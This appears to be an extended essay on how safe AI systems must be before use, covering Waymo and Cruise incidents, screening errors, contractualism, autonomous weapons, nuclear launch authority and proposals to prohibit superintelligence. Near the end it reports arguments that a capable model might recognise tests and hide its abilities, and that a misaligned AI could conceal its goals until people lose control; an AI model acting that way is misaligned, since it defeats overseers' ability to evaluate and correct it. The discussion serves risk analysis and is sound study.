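At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was loading children.

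Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop its cars during the hours when children usually board and leave buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from a federal official to the company. That would have removed most of the danger and left the taxis running for most of the day. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its update was sufficient. Given what followed, the district's request looks like the better policy, at least until someone other than Waymo had checked the update.

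Cars can also fail together without any fault in their software, for example when many need help at once from a remote team staffed for an ordinary day. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some stopped to ask remote staff for confirmation. So many asked at once that a backlog formed and stalled cars blocked the streets, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure".

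### When different errors are an advantage

If a machine and a person make different errors, each can catch some of the other's. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the example of a laboratory researcher who detects 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that detects 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3), so together they detect 94%. A tired researcher who detects only 50% would reach 85% with the same assistant. Radpour therefore objects to calling an AI unsafe on the grounds that it scores below 70% when tested alone.

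The gain depends on how much the errors overlap. If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, the two together still notice only 80% of the hazards, but if it misses none of the same hazards, they notice all of them. In the screening example, the AI and the human readers would both have missed 24 cancers if their errors had been independent. They both missed 90, presumably because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. Double reading still found 110 more cancers than the human readers found alone, but a service that assumed independent errors would have expected it to find 176 more than they did.

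People can also make their errors correlate with the machine's by trusting it too much, which Radpour considers the most dangerous situation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. A check can also fail as it did in Michigan, where the car had already stopped and the remote worker's answer made it go. A hospital that relies on a human check therefore has to measure how well the person and the AI perform together.

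### The Cruise crash

Machines can make errors that hardly any person would make. In the best-known example, a Cruise taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car had lost track of the pedestrian and misclassified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a programmed move out of the traffic lane. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

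A strange error by a machine can matter more than a familiar one, even if the injury is no worse for the victim. Engineers design tests around the mistakes they expect, so an unexpected error suggests that there may be others the tests do not cover. Cruise employees called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". Strange errors are also harder for other people to guard against, because pedestrians and ambulance crews rely on drivers behaving in familiar ways.

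Both points justify extra caution about a system's measured error rate, and a regulator could reasonably require the system to outperform human drivers by a wider margin until it has a longer record. For the particular fault, Koopman recommends that after a collision the car stay still until a remote worker has looked.

Cruise's chief executive defended keeping the other cars on the road by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. This is a poor use of the comparative standard. Even if Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers on average, every car with the same software could repeat the mistake, and a pause of a few days to add the safeguard would have done little harm. The company recalled 950 vehicles a month later.

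Meanwhile, Cruise had misled its regulators. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging when the company began to brief officials and reporters, but its first two written reports to the federal regulator omitted it. After California suspended Cruise's permits, eleven employees involved in the briefings left, including the chief executive, who resigned, and the company then cut 24% of its staff. The federal regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). Cruise also admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

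Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and one in 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to shut down driverless programmes. Koopman argues, more convincingly, that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging did more than the crash itself to end its operations. When GM, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding the taxis a year later, it gave a commercial reason, the time and resources they would need (GM, 2024).

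The false report is also a problem for anyone who supports a comparative standard, because comparisons based on crash reports are unreliable if companies leave out the worst details. It is therefore reasonable to punish a false report more severely than an honest error.

### People who would have been safe

A new system usually changes who is harmed as well as how many. In the screening example, the AI misses 30 patients whose cancers would have been found without it, and they don't benefit from its finding more cancers overall. Their complaints matter under contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which requires a policy to be justifiable to each person. On this view, people may object only on their own behalf, so many people's small objections cannot together outweigh one person's large objection, and saving one life takes priority over curing any number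 of headaches.

This theory is harder to apply when nobody yet knows who will suffer. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they get one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, but 1,000 children whose names are known die |

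Frick judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, a view called ex ante contractualism. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains that if a healthy life is worth 10 units and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for every child. Anyone choosing for a single child would prefer it to vaccine 1, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. On this view, vaccine 3 is unacceptable because 1,000 identifiable children get nothing from it.

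Ex post contractualists look instead at the result they expect. With vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so they consider vaccine 1 the right choice. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma. If people may object to results, contractualism can hardly justify any public policy that creates risk, but if they may object only to their prospects, it is unclear how the theory differs from cost-benefit analysis.

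Rüger objects to Frick's view with a case about a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is weak, and a bullet fired at it will kill the person inside. Bullets fired at the other 25 will only disfigure the hostages, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. You must choose between one shot at the weak box and 25 shots at the others. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. One shot at the weak box gives each hostage an expected well-being of 9.62, and 25 shots at the others give 9.52, so Frick's view implies that you should let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger finds it incredible that making the glass opaque could change what you should do.

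Software that reads scans raises a similar problem. A fixed program usually gives the same answer to the same scan, so once the scans exist, it is settled whose cancer the software will miss, even though nobody knows who. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, on which a complaint counts for less only if the risk is objective, not just a matter of what people know. On that view, these patients' complaints would presumably keep most of their weight.

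In the screening example, though, none of these views favours the human readers. Before screening, each patient faces a 0.12% chance of a missed cancer with the AI, compared with 0.2% with the human readers. That reduction outweighs the extra false recalls at the weights used earlier. Afterwards, either policy leads to missed cancers, and the patients whose cancers the human readers would have missed have complaints just as strong as those of the 30 whose cancers the AI misses. Contractualism gives a reason to refuse a system when the strongest complaint against using it is stronger than the strongest complaint against refusing it. A system that saves everyone a little time but occasionally kills someone could fail that test even if the total benefit were large.

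The people harmed may still be owed something. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury, so airlines can foresee that about ten will be hurt. Paying $500,000 to each person who is hurt has the same expected value as paying 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more, so a contractualist who looks only at prospects has no ground for preferring the first scheme. Endörfer calls this callous, and argues that an ex post contractualist can permit air travel if the airlines compensate people like Jeb well enough.

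His argument gives developers a reason to compensate the people their systems hurt, even if the systems are safer than the alternative and nobody was careless. But money can't fully make up for a death, so compensation works better as a condition for using a refund agent than as the only protection against a fatal error.

### When the errors fall on one group

The complaint is stronger if people can tell beforehand who will lose. The next table changes the screening example so that 10,000 of the 100,000 patients belong to a group whose scans the AI reads badly. The figures are invented.

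| Who reads the scans | Missed cancers in the group | Missed cancers among other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| AI | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Human readers for the group, AI for the others | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The AI still misses 80 fewer cancers than the human readers, but it doubles group members' risk of a missed cancer. Leaving false recalls aside, using it raises each member's risk by 0.2 percentage points and lowers each other patient's by only 0.11 points. Even on Frick's view, the most favourable of these to risky policies, using the AI for everyone would then be unacceptable.

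Instead of banning the AI, the service can keep human readers for this group and use the AI for everyone else. That policy would miss fewer cancers than using either the AI or human readers for all patients, and it would leave no group worse off than before. But the service would need to know which patients belong to the group and have enough readers for them. Otherwise, it would have to choose between missing fewer cancers overall and honoring the group's claim to equal protection.

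A regulator can require developers to report error rates separately for different groups and to show that no group does worse than under the present service. The regulator has to name the groups in advance. Almost any new system will make some people worse off, so no developer could meet the requirement if critics could later define a group as everyone the system had failed.

### Who answers for an error

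A careless surgeon can lose her licence, but nobody can punish a program. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that systems that learn from experience create a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over their behaviour to be fairly blamed for it. The argument against using them runs as follows:

1. Someone must be responsible for any serious harm that a decision causes.
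2. A system that learns can cause harm that its makers and users could neither predict nor control.
3. Nobody is responsible for harm that they could neither predict nor control.
4. Therefore, nobody may let such a system make decisions that can cause serious harm.

The second premise conflates two kinds of prediction. A developer may be unable to predict that its software will miss a certain tumour in a certain patient, but it can predict that the software will miss some tumours and use testing to estimate how many. The zero-error argument depends on this second kind of prediction. A company that releases a system knowing its error rate can be responsible for that choice, just as a carmaker is responsible for selling brakes that it knows will sometimes fail.

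Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller developed a reply like this in 2016. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance, which is a level of failure that the public authorities have accepted. If a bridge within its tolerance collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the builders are to blame if they used cheap steel, and the authorities are if they set a reckless tolerance. Responsibility for software can be divided in the same way. Some harms will then be nobody's fault, as already happens in surgery.

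Human decisions don't guarantee accountability either. In the Cruise crash, the human driver who first hit the pedestrian fled the scene, while prosecutors had a company they could charge and investigators had records from the car's own sensors. The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault.

People who want an individual to blame may still not have one, and a company can treat fines as a business expense. These are reasons to require insurance, records of every decision, and a named person with the authority to switch the system off. If a company refuses these conditions, a regulator can reasonably ban the system, but the ban is for lack of accountability, and the company can end it by accepting the conditions.

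How to respect consent depends on whether people can opt out. A hospital can tell patients that software will read their scans and let them ask for a human reader, even if that choice increases their risk. A pedestrian cannot opt out of driverless taxis, and if the right not to be put at risk required everyone's agreement, it would forbid ordinary driving too. A city can instead offer her a say in the rules, a higher standard of safety than passengers might accept for themselves, and compensation if a car hits her.

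### Autonomous weapons

Some opponents of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, say that a lower error rate would not change their minds. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that no one could fairly blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for what a truly autonomous weapon did. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, went further in 2013, writing that even if such weapons obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall, it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, in which case no level of technical competence could justify them.

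The roboticist Ronald Arkin takes the opposite view. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that a robot could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because it would not need to shoot first to protect itself and would not feel fear or anger. He compared robots with how soldiers actually behave, citing a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by unnecessarily hitting them or damaging their property. He expected robots to do better than people, not to be perfect, and he supported a moratorium until they could.

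Arkin is right that robots should not be compared with an ideal soldier. But a lower error rate per attack is not enough to justify deploying them. If robots reduce the losses of the side that has them, governments may go to war more often, and total civilian deaths could rise even as each attack became more accurate. Correlated errors are also a serious problem, since an enemy who finds one flaw might exploit it in every robot with the same software. These objections concern consequences, and evidence could in principle answer them.

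Heyns's objection, by contrast, would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, because he thinks it is wrong to give a machine the decision to kill. A critic may answer that a bomb does not understand its victims either, though a person chose the bomb's target. Even if Heyns is right, his argument does not support a zero-error standard, because it does not depend on the weapon making errors. It also does not carry over easily to scan readers or driverless cars, since nobody asks those systems to decide that a person should die.

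In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest. The proposed ban on weapons that target people rests largely on ethical objections like Heyns's, so better accuracy would not be enough to justify dropping it.

### Why people demand more of machines

Psychologists have found that people judge machines more harshly than other people for similar mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants predicted either how well business students would do, based on their applications, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first saw a statistical model make predictions, some saw a person do so, some saw both and some neither. They then chose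 whether the model's or a person's future predictions would determine their bonus.

The human predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% more for the states. Yet participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had just seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

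Later results show that this aversion is not universal. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, although experts gave it less. Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2018 that about a third of participants chose to use a model when they could not change its predictions, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them slightly.

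In 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan asked how safe a self-driving car would have to be before people would use one. In three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, they found that many people wanted it to be far safer than the average driver. They attributed this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. A driver who thinks her risk of a crash is half the average will see a car that is 40% safer than average as 20% more dangerous than driving herself.

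In a Chinese survey that Peng Liu and colleagues published in 2019, respondents demanded that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's crash rate in the insurance institute's study was about a third of the human rate, which would not meet that standard. People may also blame a self-driving car for crashes it did not cause. Julian De Freitas and colleagues published three experiments in 2025 in which 2,677 participants read about a crash that was another vehicle's fault. Participants held the maker of the blameless car more liable if the car was driving itself, because they more readily imagined what it could have done to avoid the crash.

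Explaining why people hold machines to stricter standards does not show that those standards are just a bias. The explanation counts against the standards only if people would hold them whether or not there was a good reason to. Dietvorst's experiments come close to showing this for one kind of case. The participants wanted accurate predictions, and the model's were better. There was no shared fault, no unfair distribution of harm and no harm for which nobody could be blamed. Those who rejected the model lost money. A hospital manager who drops a better scan reader after seeing one mistake, and for no other reason, is probably making the same error.

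The car studies are less conclusive. Most drivers cannot be safer than the median driver, so some of the people who demanded a very safe car overestimated how safely they drive, but others are careful drivers with good reason to demand one. Deciding what to ride in is also different from deciding, as a regulator, what to allow. An overconfident driver may refuse to buy a car that would protect her, but her refusal gives the regulator no reason to keep it from her neighbour.

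The findings therefore undermine a stricter standard if its only support is that people feel worse about a machine's mistakes. They do not affect the case for limiting a shared fault, protecting a group that the system serves badly, or making a company answer for the harm it does, which would hold even if nobody were averse to algorithms. One way to tell which kind of objection a critic has is to ask what would change her mind. She is asking for safeguards if staged updates, separate error rates for each group and guaranteed compensation would satisfy her. If nothing would, and she has no objection that would also apply to a machine that never erred, she is demanding zero errors.

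## When strong precaution is justified

Some critics would refuse an AI system even if it erred less often than people do, because its worst failure would be too terrible to risk. The simplest rule behind this attitude is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities. Many philosophers have used it to make the precautionary principle precise.

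As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example, in which higher numbers are better.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 |
| B | 15 | 5 |

Maximin selects A because A's worst outcome is 6 and B's is 5. But if scenario 1 has a 99% chance, B is worth 14.9 on average and A only 6.99. Choosing A therefore gives up almost eight units on average to avoid a 1% chance of being one unit worse off. That would make sense only if the difference between 5 and 6 were important, such as the difference between death and survival.

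Cautious rules can also conflict. Hansson imagines a dying lake that might recover if someone added iron acetate. He assigns a value of −12 to the lake's death and −5 to the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water.

| Option | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Minimax regret instead selects the choice that could fall least short of the best one available. Treating the lake could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by 7, so this rule recommends treatment.

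*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two possible justifications for rules that emphasise the worst case. The first is that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second, which does not depend on missing information, is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight in their own right. Someone who accepts the second could apply it to software with a well-measured error rate, but would also have to apply it to the deaths that the software prevents.

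### Gardiner's four conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
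4. The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. A family gives up a premium it will hardly miss and avoids a loss it could not bear.

Most disputes about new technology concern the second condition, since developers usually promise large gains. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This reading leads to the problem Stewart raised, because anyone who accepts it must say that no benefit, however large, could justify a sufficiently greater chance of such an outcome.

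Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision "relatively easy", so that rules that usually conflict all give the same answer. Suppose a project is worth 10 if a feared disaster does not follow and −1,000 if it does, while a precaution is worth 9 either way. Maximin, minimax regret and an average that treats the two outcomes as equally likely all recommend the precaution. Now suppose the precaution is worth −600 either way. Maximin still recommends it, but the other two rules favour the project, and their agreement in the first case doesn't show which rule to follow here.

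In 2011 the philosopher Greg Bognar went further, arguing that nobody needs Gardiner's rule if averaging with equal probabilities gives the same answers and also works in other cases. Defenders of the rule reply that assigning equal probabilities to outcomes nobody understands creates an illusion of control. This is a fair criticism of Bognar's method, but it doesn't answer Steel's objection. Gardiner's conditions are still useful for identifying decisions in which precaution should win without further argument. When a decision doesn't meet those conditions, precaution needs a different justification.

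### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that anyone who makes an irreversible choice gives up the chance to use information that arrives later. Keeping the choice open therefore has value, which economists call option value. Despite his objections to the strong precautionary principle, Sunstein used this idea to defend a narrower one, under which governments should be willing to pay something to avoid irreversible harm while they learn more.

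Suppose an electricity company is deciding whether to let an AI run its grid. To adopt it, the company would scrap its manual control rooms and dismiss the operators, and it could not rebuild that capacity. The AI would bring benefits worth 10 in the first year. From the second year, it would bring benefits worth 100 if it is reliable and losses of 120 if it is not. By then, other companies' experience will have shown whether the AI is reliable.

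| Policy | AI is reliable (60%) | AI is unreliable (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt now and scrap the control rooms | 110 | −110 | 22 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adopt now but keep the control rooms | 110 | 10 | 70 |

If the company compares only adopting now with never adopting, it will adopt, for an expected gain of 22. Waiting is worth 60, because the company can then avoid the loss. But if it can keep the control rooms at little cost, it should adopt the AI immediately. The argument is therefore against making the choice irreversible, and it counts against using the AI only when adoption would have that effect.

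For waiting to be worthwhile, the company must also learn something from it. If nobody else were trying the AI, the company would know no more after a year and would lose the 10 units. Even with the information, waiting is worthwhile only if the first year's benefits are below 48. For a hospital whose patients die for lack of a radiologist, the benefits might well exceed the equivalent limit.

The word "irreversible" needs care because every death is irreversible, including that of a patient waiting for a scan. Option value gives special weight to harms that remove later choices, as when a company destroys its only alternative or a species dies out.

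### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and four co-authors made a more radical argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing his whole fortune or humanity dying out. If a society repeatedly takes an independent risk p of ruin, its chance of ruin after n repetitions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Taking a 1% risk of ruin 100 times gives a 63% chance of ruin overall. A risk of one in 10,000 reaches the same level after 10,000 repetitions. Each risk may look reasonable on its own, but the reasons for taking it once apply equally to taking it again.

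Taleb and his co-authors argue that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They apply this argument only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. They therefore call for severe limits on genetically modified crops but not on nuclear power, because they consider its possible harm more limited and better understood.

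The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was broadly sympathetic. He agreed that risks that strike everybody together should be treated differently from separate ones such as car crashes, but he distrusted arguments that rest on a burden of proof or on "scientific near-certainty". Some readers of his blog were harsher. One objected that extinction would only prevent further gains, so the loss would be finite if those gains were finite. Another pointed out that modified crops might also have very large benefits.

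If any chance of ruin is infinitely bad, it also follows that a 1% chance is as bad as a 50% chance, and a government has no reason to prefer the smaller. Taleb and his co-authors avoid forbidding everything by treating some risks as practically zero, arguing that the earth has survived natural variation for billions of years. This is a plausibility threshold, and a biologist who thinks genetically modified crops resemble natural variation will place them below it.

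The arithmetic holds even if the harm is finite, but only if the risk stays roughly constant. If the first risk is 1% and each later one is half the one before, the total never reaches 2%. So the total risk from a series of AI models depends largely on whether developers learn to control them faster than the models become more dangerous. It is also reasonable to count losing everything as more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, since survivors of the smaller loss can rebuild.

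### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Decision theory normally starts from a complete list of what might be true, and treats each item as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski (2026) relax both requirements in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They give each possible state of the world a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list, and add a state meaning "none of the above". The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. Nobody can say how well each option would do in the extra state, so the decision-maker sets only upper and lower limits on how well it would do there.

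Suppose a city could let an AI run its water supply or keep the present system.

| State | Weight | How much better the AI would be |
|---|---|---|
| The AI works as planned | 1 | 30 |
| Known faults appear | 1 | −10 |
| None of the above | 0.1 | Between −500 and −10 |

Without the last row, the AI is ahead by 20. Adding that row subtracts between 1 and 50, so the weighted total could favour either option. Minimax regret favours refusing the AI, because the city's greatest weighted regret is 50 (0.1 × 500) if it adopts the AI and 30 if it refuses. It would favour adopting the AI if the weight on the unlisted state were below 0.06.

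This is a precise version of the claim that people should be wary of what they cannot foresee, which makes its assumptions easy to find. It assumes that surprises from the AI will be unpleasant and that the familiar option has none, but an ageing water system may also bring surprises. If the AI might also bring unforeseen benefits worth up to 500, refusing it would carry a regret of 50 too, and the options would tie. The weight of 0.1 is also a judgement, though the method Li and colleagues used to estimate how often new kinds of failure appear could inform it.

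Dominitz and Manski tried to adapt maximin in the same way and found that it worked badly. If every outcome has a positive value, an impossible state, which has a weight of zero, gives every option a score of zero. Zero is then the worst score for each option, so they all tie.

### Catastrophes caused by the remedy

Manson identified a flaw in the most extreme precautionary principle, which he calls the "catastrophe principle" and which requires precaution whenever an activity might conceivably cause a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain his objection by comparing the principle with Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of eternal punishment justifies believing in God. Critics of the wager reply that God might instead punish people who believe only out of caution. Similarly, banning an AI system might conceivably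 lead to catastrophe, for instance by preventing the discovery of a drug that would have stopped a pandemic. If a bare possibility is enough, the principle forbids the ban as well. Many supporters of the precautionary principle limit it to catastrophes, but this does not answer the objection.

Calculating expected deaths does not remove the difficulty. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people raises the total to 10 billion. With the largest estimates of how many people might ever live, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives trillions of expected deaths. Yet Häggström thinks he runs a higher risk than that of setting off a global catastrophe each time he crosses a street, so nobody could live by such calculations.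 He gives the figure of 8,000 serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of vast harm.

A precautionary principle therefore needs a plausibility threshold, which Hopster reports the philosopher Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". The threshold is hard to set because, as Turner and Hartzell point out, every fear would meet a very low one, while meeting a high one would require the scientific evidence whose absence was the reason for precaution.

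Expressing the threshold as a probability does not help when nobody knows the probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this problem for proposals to protect AI systems that have a significant chance of being able to suffer. Nobody can apply such a rule with confidence without being able to tell whether a system meets the threshold.

Asking for a mechanism that other people can check is more practical. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a civilisation-scale catastrophe requires both a process that could do that much damage and safeguards that fail to stop it. Someone who claims that a system threatens catastrophe should be able to describe both. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a fear specific enough to check by calculation. Three of them calculated that ignition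 was very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test had gone ahead in July 1945 despite the remaining doubt, and scientists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere.

The same threshold has to apply to the remedy, so Manson's objection counts against a ban only if the ban itself could plausibly lead to catastrophe.

### Cars, scans and nuclear weapons

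The table applies Gardiner's conditions and the three further grounds to four uses of AI.

| Condition | Driving system | Diagnostic tool | Authority to launch nuclear weapons | AI far more capable than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Only for rare shared faults | Only for new settings and slow effects | Yes | Yes |
| Little to gain above the safe minimum | No | No | Yes, for most nuclear states | Disputed |
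| Unacceptable worst outcome | Only with a very large fleet | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic threat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Removes later choices | No | Only if hospitals lose their radiologists | Yes | Yes, if people lose control |
| Possible ruin | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Important unlisted outcomes | Some | Some | Yes | Yes |

Driving systems do not meet the first two conditions. Waymo's cars have a measured crash rate, and human drivers kill so many people that the possible gains are large. Precaution is still useful against faults that affect every car at once, and it matters more as the fleet grows. A bad update to 3,000 taxis could do terrible but limited harm, while the same update to every car in the country might kill thousands of people before anyone could stop it. Releasing updates in stages would limit that danger.

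A diagnostic tool can also have a measured error rate, and refusing it can lead to deaths. Its main irreversible danger, as with the electricity company, is losing the people who could do the work without it. A hospital that adopts the software and immediately closes its radiology training programme may have nobody to take over if a serious fault appears five years later. The hospital can instead use the software from the start and keep the programme running until the software has a long record.

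Strong precaution is justified before a government lets an AI fire nuclear missiles without a person's approval, because nobody has data on how often such a system would start a war by mistake, and a ballistic missile can't be recalled after launch. Such a mistake is realistic, since warning systems have failed before. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If an AI received one convincing false alarm a year and had a 1% chance of launching in response to each, the chance of a mistaken launch within 50 years would be about 40%.

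The gains are small, since the AI would mainly save a few minutes. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate later, so it gains little from a faster decision, even though an enemy's first strike might kill its leaders before they could respond. A country without such submarines would gain more, so the second condition is less clearly met there.

Someone who favours a comparative standard might object that a frightened president could be worse than the AI, with a 2% chance of acting on each false alarm. But a government could require both to approve a launch. If their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to 0.02% per alarm, or about 1% over 50 years. The real figure would be higher, because a president might defer to the machine, but requiring the AI's approval as well as the president's cannot cause a launch that the president would have refused.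 The government only has to deny the AI the power to launch alone. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is one of Steel's easy cases, but governments still had to make the decision.

### The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligence in the United States. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component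 of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty that goes further, forbidding any activity that "materially" advances toward superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

Häggström gives the underlying argument:

1. It is possible, perhaps soon, to build AI that is far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world.
2. Unless developers successfully align such an AI's goals with human values, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense.
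3. Developers have not shown that they can do this, and their present tests cannot show it.
4. Therefore, they should hold back until they can demonstrate that the risk is small.

He compares a company releasing ever more advanced AI with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He admits that an AI model does far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill billions of people. The company also has no reliable estimate of the risk and, unlike the driver, has not asked the people it would put in danger.

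His criticism of the tests is the most important part. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Developers can then trust a good result only if they already know that the model is not deceiving them, which is part of what they wanted to find out. A record of safe releases is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50 releases without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to 6% per release, even if the next model were no more capable than the last.

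Supporters of prohibition also argue that people would get no second chance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* analyses an argument in which a misaligned AI conceals its goals until people have lost control, so they get no useful warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, they would have to control its use as well as the training of other dangerous systems.

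These claims can be challenged at several points. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists barriers between a dangerous capability and an irreversible disaster. The developer might never deploy the system, its permissions might limit what it can do, or people might contain the failure. Even after a catastrophe, enough people and knowledge might survive to rebuild. Häggström's argument establishes a realistic threat if an AI could plausibly get past all these barriers. The argument does not depend on his personal estimate that the current risk is a double-digit percentage.

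### One release or all of them

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that people state the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He called this number a person's "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers it faces anyway. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because at 2% per release humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

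Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, finds the same difficulty in the precautionary principle. Suppose the principle applies to any risk of extinction above 1%, and each new model adds 0.1%. No single release reaches the threshold, and because each model brings large benefits, the principle may even support releasing it. But thirty releases together carry a risk of about 3%, so under the principle the series should be stopped. The principle does not specify whether a government should judge each release or the whole series. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given their record on climate change.

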